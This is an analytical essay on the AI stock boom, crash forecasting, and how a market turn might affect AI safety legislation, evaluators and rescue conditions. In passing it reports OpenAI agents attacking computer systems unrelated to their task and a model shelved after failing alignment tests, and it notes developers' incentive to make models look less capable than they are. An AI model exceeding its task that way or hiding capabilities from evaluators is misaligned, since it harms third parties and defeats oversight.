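Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, propose combining estimates of fundamental value, tests for explosive prices, measures of hype and share issuance, and calculations of whether AI spending can pay for itself. They plan a test and review existing evidence, but make no new estimates. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see the greatest danger in highly valued private AI developers, software companies with thin profits, and speculative data centres, and think prices are best supported at chip makers with large revenues.

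How much a data centre must earn to pay back its investors depends heavily on how long its equipment lasts, which is uncertain. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and its investors require a return of 10% a year. If the equipment lasts five years, the centre must earn $2 billion a year to replace it and $1 billion a year for the investors, on top of its running costs. If the equipment lasts three years, the total rises from $3 billion to $4.3 billion a year.

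Sarkar and Wells found some of their strongest signals among the same chip makers that Wang and Chen consider relatively well supported. Both could be right, because Chen and colleagues argue that a sensible price can grow explosively when revenue is growing rapidly. Wang and Chen worry more about private developers, which have no daily share prices to test.

A simpler approach is to compare the boom's age with how long earlier ones lasted. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Michael Hartnett, a strategist at Bank of America, had counted ten share bubbles since 1900, which lasted just over two and a half years on average. The AI rally was already in its third year, and the Nasdaq went on rising to a record in October. An average taken only from booms that ended badly is a poor guide to when a boom will end, especially since the ten probably varied widely in length.

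### The official warnings of 2025 and 2026

On October 8, 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that AI companies' shares looked especially expensive. The same day, Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), compared share valuations with those of the internet boom. The European Central Bank voiced similar concerns in November. In January 2026, the IMF listed a reassessment of what AI can deliver among the main risks to the world economy.

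The Nasdaq Composite closed at about 23,000 on the day of the first two warnings, from the Bank and the IMF. It rose by about 20% to its record a year later, then fell in the sell-off of autumn 2026. On December 4, 2026, it was 12% below the record but still about 5% above its level on the day of the warnings. An investor who sold because of the warnings would have avoided that fall but missed the larger rise before it.

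That test is somewhat unfair, because officials were describing a vulnerability, not advising anyone to sell. But they gave no probability or deadline, so almost any outcome would be consistent with their warnings. A warning that gave a one-in-two chance of a 40% fall within two years would have been more useful for planning and easier to judge afterwards.

Analysts and journalists are also unlikely to foresee a turn reliably. *Bubble Beliefs*, by Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood (abstract in The Capital Spectator's *Research Review*, 2025), examines individual American shares that soared and then crashed. The press rarely used the word "bubble", even as prices collapsed, and forecasts were most optimistic before the risk of a crash was greatest. The peak could also be hard to recognise. About a quarter of the shares took more than a year to fall by half, according to a summary in the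 newsletter klementoninvesting, *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon*.

The study covers only shares that crashed, so it can show that people seldom talked of a bubble beforehand, but not how often a crash follows when they do. It therefore does not support a claim as broad as the newsletter's title, which would be comforting in the AI boom because people have talked about an AI bubble for more than a year.

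### Whether changes in public risk tolerance can be forecast

The date of a crash is hard to forecast partly because investors act on forecasts, as they do in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model. Predicting an accident such as a railway collision, by contrast, does not bring it forward and may prevent it. The timing of accidents is unpredictable because they depend on chance combinations, such as a stalled train, a steep hill and a weak brake.

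People can often estimate how likely a serious accident is. British inspectors had known for eleven years about the brake that failed in the Armagh rail accident. If a serious accident has a one in ten chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one within five years is 41%, though nobody can predict which year it will happen.

The yearly chance of a serious accident with a new technology changes as more people use it. Suppose the chance is 2% in the first year and doubles each year along with use. The chance of at least one serious accident over five years is then 51%, compared with about 10% if the yearly chance stayed at 2%. For AI, even the starting figure is unknown. OpenAI has published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many tasks the agents performed and how many failures went unnoticed.

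The American psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that people react most strongly to hazards they find dreadful and unfamiliar, and that the number of deaths is a poor guide to how strongly they will react. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody directly but did enormous damage to the nuclear industry. If he is right, it is possible to predict which kinds of accident would cause a strong public reaction, but it remains uncertain whether the reaction would last long enough to count as a regime shift.

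The public's tolerance for risk can also change without an accident, as it seems to have done in 2023, when Americans grew more worried about AI. Polls can show such a change as it happens, and elections test it on dates known in advance. The vote against data centres in November 2026 was easier to foresee than the market's response to it.

### Preparation that fits the error rates

Preparing for a crash is worthwhile if it costs less than the probability of the crash multiplied by what the preparation would save in one. With no signal to go on, an American industry has a 14% chance of crashing within two years, so preparation should cost less than about a seventh of what it would save. After the industry's shares double in price, preparation can cost up to about half of what it would save. Preparing can therefore be worthwhile even when the signal is wrong nearly half the time. Greenwood,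 Hanson and colleagues similarly calculate that governments should ignore the warning signs of a banking crisis only if false alarms are extremely costly compared with missed crises.

The same error rates are a reason to avoid actions that depend on the date of the turn. Even when a crash follows the signal, prices first rise another 30% on average, so a short seller who borrows shares at the signal may run out of money before the crash. A bank supervisor who responds by requiring lenders to hold more capital can wait. The extra capital has a cost, but it also protects against other losses if the boom continues. Precautions also have to last long enough, since one that expired after six months would end, on average, just as prices peaked.

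An accident may come without warning, so preparations for it have to be permanent and cheap enough to maintain in years without one. If the chance of a serious accident is one in ten each year, keeping inspection records and a draft rule up to date makes sense when it costs less per year than a tenth of what they would save after an accident.

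## Whether AI safety governance can use a turn

Some people who want stricter rules on AI think a crash in AI shares is their best chance of getting them. Others expect a crash to make such rules harder to pass and AI companies less careful. Neither side can cite an AI crash as evidence, because the fall in autumn 2026 was still small compared with those in earlier booms. But earlier crashes show how companies and legislators behave when money runs short, and 2026 shows what AI companies asked for while they could still raise money easily.

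### Less money for computing and for safety work

A deep crash would probably slow AI progress by making computing harder to finance. Ramzanali (*After the AI Crash*, 2026) expects companies to stop building data centres if investors lose faith in the returns. Companies that rent out computing power and rely on debt would be affected first. CoreWeave is one such company, and the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record high on November 5, 2026, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

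Construction would not stop at once. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Bubble Politics* that investors have already committed most of the money for the next few years of building. British railway companies kept building for years after their shares peaked, partly because shareholders still owed instalments. AI companies may find their commitments easier to renegotiate, so their spending could fall sooner.

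Researchers would also keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. Suppose that each year the number of chips doubles and better methods triple what each chip can achieve, so that total capacity grows sixfold. If a crash stopped the number of chips from growing, capacity would still triple each year. Companies would need about 3.3 years to make the gains they would otherwise make in two, a delay of roughly 15 months. The real delay might be longer, because researchers need chips to test new methods.

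A delay of that length could matter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if researchers used the time to make models safer.

It is doubtful that they would have the money to do so. There is no direct evidence of what happens to AI safety budgets in a crash, but Ramzanali predicts that companies would cut research and development along with other spending that brings in no immediate revenue. Research on the dangers of future models, which earns nothing soon, would be easier to cut than safety work that stops a chatbot from giving embarrassing answers, which also helps sell the product.

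Suppose a company employs 900 researchers to make its models more capable and 100 to make them safer. If it dismisses a third of the first group and half of the second, 600 capability researchers and 50 safety researchers remain. Its models improve more slowly, but each safety researcher has to keep up with the work of 12 capability researchers instead of nine.

Independent safety researchers depend on donors, whose wealth can disappear too. The FTX Future Fund, which had promised grants for AI safety research, collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Its staff resigned and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments.

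A crash could also leave a lot of second-hand computing power for sale, as the internet crash left cheap fibre-optic cable. That might help safety researchers, or developers with weak safeguards. *When it all comes crashing down*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes the work of Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, who expects neither effect to be large enough to challenge the dominant companies because AI chips wear out quickly and lose most of their value within a few years.

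### Competition at home and from China

A crash could ease the race between AI developers by leaving fewer of them. *Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts* (MacCarthy, 2025) suggests that if OpenAI failed, another company, probably Microsoft, would take over its operations. A regulator would then have fewer companies to supervise. But the survivors would need revenue more urgently, and a company running out of cash has a reason to release a model before it finishes testing. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

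Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) warns that a crash could also make an international agreement on AI harder to reach. American companies short of money would raise prices and concentrate on wealthy customers and defence contracts. Chinese companies, with state support and cheaper models, would win customers in developing countries, who would find it costly to switch later. Rules on AI would then diverge further, with the United States focused on military uses and China on spreading its products.

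This scenario's assumption that language models were reaching a plateau is outdated. Amodei reported in September 2026 that progress had become drastically faster since the summer. But the argument about China does not depend on a plateau, because investors can lose money on a technology that keeps improving.

Past crashes provide mixed support for Chatham House's argument. After the electric lighting crash of 1882, the British electrical industry struggled to raise money for a decade, and by the end of the century American and German companies such as General Electric and Siemens led the world. British law and cheap gas also held the industry back. After the dot-com crash of 2000, by contrast, American companies came to dominate the internet even though American investors had lost the most.

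American AI developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to a passage by Amodei reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A crash that delayed only American companies by 15 months would erase that lead. Opponents of safety rules would then have a stronger argument that the country could not risk adopting them. But Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Bulletin that a bust would "deflate some froth on both sides", even if China's focus on practical uses leaves it less exposed.

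### Whether the companies would lose influence

Campaigners who hope for a crash expect it to weaken AI companies politically. Executives would be busy saving their businesses, journalists would turn hostile, and politicians would have less to gain from ties to the industry. Artists, environmentalists and workers who already object to AI could then join safety advocates in demanding limits on computing, tighter rules on data collection, and legal liability for harm. The campaigners concede that the public might stop believing in very powerful AI, but their best reply is that a limit on computing restrains dangerous models whatever its supporters' motives.

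Earlier crashes offer only partial encouragement for AI safety governance. Legislators turned against financiers after 1929 and 2000, but the laws they passed mostly concerned finance, and the proposal for internet privacy failed. Companies in trouble can also lobby hard, as the utilities did in 1935. The largest AI companies have profits from advertising, software and cloud computing, so they could afford to lobby through a long slump.

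On October 24, before the worst of the 2026 sell-off, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that Washington was also losing patience with AI executives and increasingly saw them as a political liability.

A weaker industry might even mean a weaker lobby for safety rules. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were among the most prominent people asking for limits on AI. If they lost influence, companies that oppose such limits might gain it. A developer close to bankruptcy might also withdraw its support for rules it could no longer afford to follow.

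### Whether a crash would discredit the warnings

Leicht thinks a crash would mainly damage the credibility of people who take AI seriously. AI policy specialists earned their reputations by predicting faster progress than most people expected, and they often cited huge investments as evidence. If those investments failed, legislators would remember the earlier claims and treat the specialists as part of the hype.

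A crash would hurt safety proposals in particular, because the case for them often rests on forecasts of very powerful AI. Leicht notes that they already lack a reliable base of political support in America, because many on the right dislike regulation and many on the left distrust the claim that AI will transform the world. A crash would give both groups an excuse to dismiss the danger. Populist politicians could then pass crude restrictions that did little to reduce it.

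Leicht considers the loss of credibility dangerous because he thinks AI progress would continue. Legislators might lose interest while companies kept building more capable systems. He advises specialists who have tied their case to rapid growth to keep quiet for a while, because insisting that they were right all along would only remind people of their old predictions. He thinks a small crash could help in the long run if legislators learned from it to judge AI by more than its commercial success.

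A crash would be weak evidence against powerful AI. Suppose a legislator thinks AI has an even chance of soon becoming very powerful, and that a crash is 40% likely if it does and 60% likely if it doesn't. After a crash, she should lower her estimate only from 50% to 40%. Railways, electricity and the internet all spread widely after their crashes. Leicht worries that legislators will not reason this way, and the history of AI supports him. Enthusiasm for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the 1980s, in slumps researchers call AI winters.

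But warnings about visible harm depend less on anyone's reputation as a forecaster. In 1889 New Yorkers could fear a live wire whether or not they believed electric lighting had a future. Leicht wrote in the months around OpenAI's 2025 release of GPT-5, before the AI incidents of 2026 gave legislators examples of misbehaving systems. Safety advocates who base their case on such incidents would have less to lose in a crash than those who base it on forecasts.

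### Pressure for a rescue

In a severe crash, AI companies or their lenders might ask the government for help. MacCarthy writes that OpenAI's chief financial officer had already raised the idea of government support by November 2025, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, denied wanting a bailout, saying, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail."

The strength of the pressure would depend on how far the losses spread. Ramzanali warns that a crash on the scale of 2000 could destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth, compared with $17 trillion in the crisis of 2007 to 2009, and that private loans to data centres could pass the losses to pension funds and insurers. In *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?* (Hendrix, 2025), the economist Ryan Cummings expects less damage than in 2008, because most Americans' wealth is in their homes and the housing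 crash hit the assets of banks everywhere. If he is right, a government could more easily let AI companies fail.

A government rescue of an AI company could help or harm safety. The government could demand safety measures in return for its money, but if it took shares, it would also gain an interest in the company's growth. Odlyzko told the Bulletin that another round of bailouts would probably increase political polarization. Voters who resented the rescue might support harsh measures against AI companies, but those measures wouldn't necessarily make AI models safer.

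### Laws drafted for the crash

Ramzanali wants Congress to prepare for a crash, because legislators rushing to respond to one tend to shelve reforms that take time to design. He opposes bailouts and argues that any public money should bring a public benefit, such as a stake in the company. He draws on work by the legal scholar Ganesh Sitaraman and others, who favour measures that make the whole economy more resilient.

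His proposals are mainly economic. Congress would restrict chip makers' investments in their own customers, and prosecutors would pursue fraud. The government would turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud open to researchers and others. The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* explains that a company would have to choose between developing AI models and owning data centres, much as the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 made banks choose between taking deposits and dealing in securities. A new agency would regulate AI and digital markets.

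This position fits the historical record better than the other positions on a crash. The laws that followed earlier crashes had similar aims, and some had been in preparation for years. Senator Carter Glass introduced a banking bill in 1930, three years before Congress separated commercial and investment banks. Both parties have also shown some interest in planning for an AI crash. Vanderbilt Law School held an event on the subject with the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn.

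The proposals would affect AI safety only indirectly. A public cloud could give safety researchers computing power that they cannot afford now, and a new agency could employ people who know how to test models. But separating developers from data centres might increase competition between developers, which could encourage them to take more risks. Even if Congress passed the whole programme, it would still have to decide who may train a dangerous model.

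### The calls for slower AI in 2026

AI companies and their employees began asking for limits while investors were still enthusiastic:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Main concern | Timing relative to the fall in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 28 | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies ask the US government to support tools for pacing AI development | AI that automates its own development | Before the Nasdaq's October record |
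| September 12 | Amodei calls for slower progress | Rapid self-improvement and misbehaving agents | Before the record |
| September 28 | News emerges that OpenAI has shelved a model | Failure to meet its alignment standards | Before the record |
| October 16 | Politico publishes a bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress | Catastrophic risks | Before October's steepest losses |
| November 30 | Amodei proposes principles for a law and announces a training delay | Security and alignment | After the sell-off of early November |

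Amodei gave two reasons for his call in September, neither of them financial. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed evaluators inside AI companies, limits agreed between companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with other governments.

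OpenAI's safety chief said that the shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). These steps came before the losses, so the companies did not need a crash to become more cautious.

It is more plausible that the calls unsettled investors. The Nasdaq Composite fell 0.56% to 26,186 on September 14, the first trading day after Amodei's essay. *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (Xinhua, 2026) blamed the calls for a slowdown, along with rising bond yields and oil prices. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Nvidia fell more than 3% while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Shares moved in much the same pattern the day after the midterm elections, which suggests that investors took the calls seriously.

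The effect on the whole market was small and brief. The Nasdaq rose about 5% from that day's close to its October record. When it fell later that month, reporters pointed to other causes. The News International's *US tech stocks tumble as AI spending jitters spark market sell-off* (2026) attributed a 2.58% drop to worries about the cost of AI infrastructure. A week later, *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) described disappointing results at Alphabet, Amazon and Intel, whose shares lost 29% in a day.

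Neither rising nor falling prices led to a law. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the warnings had met political intransigence. On September 29 the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but there was still no new law by the end of November (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The election may matter more than the sell-off. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and their leaders have called for an AI bill, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says President Trump may respond coolly. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

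### How much time the companies' steps would gain

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on using AI to improve AI, and government power to pace the most advanced development. He opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the technology's benefits.

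He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and no incident had prompted the delay. A shortage of money is unlikely to be the real reason, since Anthropic had raised about $81 billion eleven days earlier.

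Delaying the training run may gain very little time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a research group, forecasts that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Research continues during the delay, so the company can start the run later with better methods. Lifland thinks the model behind the forecast slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

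Waiting periods have a larger effect in the same forecasts. Under Amodei's proposed law, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If it kept this wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

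*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reached a similar result for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The gain is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is less reassuring than if they were independent. But even allowing for a large error, the six-week delay would be far shorter than the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

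Lifland concludes that only several years of slower development could make the risk very small, and that this would require an agreement with China. If so, a crash that slowed the whole industry for a year would gain more time than the voluntary steps of 2026, but not enough to make the risk very small.

Investors did not react badly to Anthropic's delay. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report relayed by the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning is weak evidence, especially for a newly listed company, but it suggests that a modest safety measure doesn't have to alarm shareholders.

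### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were seeking rules that would protect them from competitors. He argues that safety rules impose fixed costs. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would take 0.04% of a company's revenue if that revenue were $50 billion, and 20% if it were $100 million. Sacks added that the plan would not work for the many small, customized models that businesses use.

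A law could exempt small companies and apply only to the most capable models. That would answer much of the objection about cost but leave out some dangerous systems. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, because people can download them and remove their safeguards.

Anthropic's drafts offer mixed evidence about its motives. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the bill Politico published would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. By the end of November, Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, and he wanted companies to remain liable for harm. *On Dario’s Second Pacing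 the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports his passages on both points. A company that only wanted protection would have little reason to ask for either. The change came after shares had fallen, but also after the election and safety advocates' criticism of the bill, so it is not evidence that the sell-off made Anthropic more willing to accept regulation.

Sacks had raised another objection in September, that companies do not need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Anthropic's training delay shows that he was right about a single company. But a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival, and an agreement among competitors to slow down together could break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

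### Preparations that need no date

Nobody can reliably predict when AI shares will crash, so the most useful preparations would also work if the boom continued or an accident came first. Some American states already use this approach to protect electricity customers. MacCarthy recommends that data centres pay for their grid connections in advance and commit to minimum charges, so that other customers do not bear the cost if demand collapses. According to the Bulletin, nearly 30 states have proposed or approved special rates for large users. AI safety governance could take a similar approach.

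Safety specialists could draft bills in advance, as the railway inspectors had effectively done before the Armagh collision. But political institutions move slowly, as Amodei argued in a June 2026 essay, and a bill that named particular tests or amounts of computing could be obsolete before Congress voted on it. Leaving those details to an agency would help if the agency had enough expertise. Drafting also favours whoever can pay for it. Anthropic had a bill ready in October 2026, while smaller groups may have only a list of demands.

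A law could instead set duties that begin when a model passes a measured threshold, such as the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack without help. These duties would apply in a boom or a slump, but their weakness is measurement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized an OpenAI proposal for describing the override of state laws in much more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on.

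Even a fairly good test would make many mistakes. Suppose five of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also flags 10% of the others. It would flag about 14 models, only four of them dangerous, and miss one dangerous model. Regulators would need a second, more careful examination before imposing costly restrictions, and developers would still have an incentive to make a model look less capable than it is.

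Duties could also begin after an incident. Mackenzie Arnold, managing director for American policy at the legal research institute LawAI, says voluntary reports have proved insufficient. Arnold wants mandatory reporting, the power to investigate serious incidents, and a planned government response before the next major one. But companies may stop looking for failures if reporting one brings a heavy penalty. A law could punish concealment more severely than the failure itself. Such a law would still do nothing about a disaster that came without smaller incidents first.

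Evaluators need funding that does not disappear when AI companies cut costs. A fee on the companies' revenue would make evaluators less dependent on any one company, but the income from it would still fall in a slump. Suppose a fee of 0.3% on combined revenue of $50 billion raises $150 million a year, and the evaluators spend $100 million and save the rest. After four years they would have $200 million. If revenue then fell by 60%, the fee would raise $60 million a year, and the savings would cover the $40 million annual shortfall for five years.

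Evaluators with secure funding can still lose their independence. Enron supplied less than 1% of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion in 2000, yet the firm approved Enron's misleading accounts. Evaluators who work inside a company may come to share its outlook or hope to be hired by it. A legislature can also divert a reserve to other uses. Evaluators also need the right to publish what they find.

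A government that rescues a company could set conditions when the company is least able to refuse them. In May 2009, while General Motors and Chrysler depended on government loans, they joined other carmakers in accepting a stricter national standard for fuel economy. The loans were one reason, but carmakers also wanted to avoid separate rules in California. For an AI company, conditions could include access for evaluators and a minimum budget for safety research.

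Safety conditions attached to a government rescue loan may end when the company repays it. In June 2009 ten large American banks repaid $68 billion of public money, which released them from limits on executives' pay. Officials who negotiate a rescue over a weekend may also forget safety, so they would need the list of conditions beforehand. The companies with the most capable models may never need a rescue.

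Scheduled reviews could keep rules from being gradually weakened after the public loses interest. Coffee objects to laws that expire automatically, so a law could instead stay in force and require a public review every two years, with new evidence on its costs and on the incidents it had prevented or missed. The industry could still use a review to weaken the law, especially if the review fell during the next boom. The British government abolished Dalhousie's Railway Board during a boom.

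Relying on a single agency adds another risk. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* questions the usual assumption that the executive branch will supply the expertise and oversight for AI, and asks how governance could keep working when a key institution fails. State laws and liability in the courts could serve as partial backups, but they would complicate compliance, which is why many companies want a single federal law.

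### The case against using a panic

A more basic objection to using a panic to pass safety rules is that frightened or angry legislators may not examine whether a measure works, and the people with a bill ready may be those with the most to gain from it. Using anger over lost savings to pass rules on a different danger is also somewhat dishonest. If voters later felt misled, they could turn against the rules and the people who proposed them, causing the loss of credibility that Leicht fears.

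Waiting for calm has its own drawbacks, because a boom distorts judgement too. Legislators whose constituents are growing richer from AI shares may underestimate the dangers of AI, and companies can use their high valuations to pay for lobbying. Congress had a calm period to examine auditors before 2000 and left the law unchanged.

The objection is strongest against proposals that nobody saw before the crash. Advocates can reduce the danger by publishing their drafts early, inviting opponents to criticize them, and trying out measures such as embedded evaluators while the companies can still afford them. They can also drop any rule they would not defend if share prices were rising. A rule that passes this test might still be a mistake, but the panic would affect only the timing of its passage.
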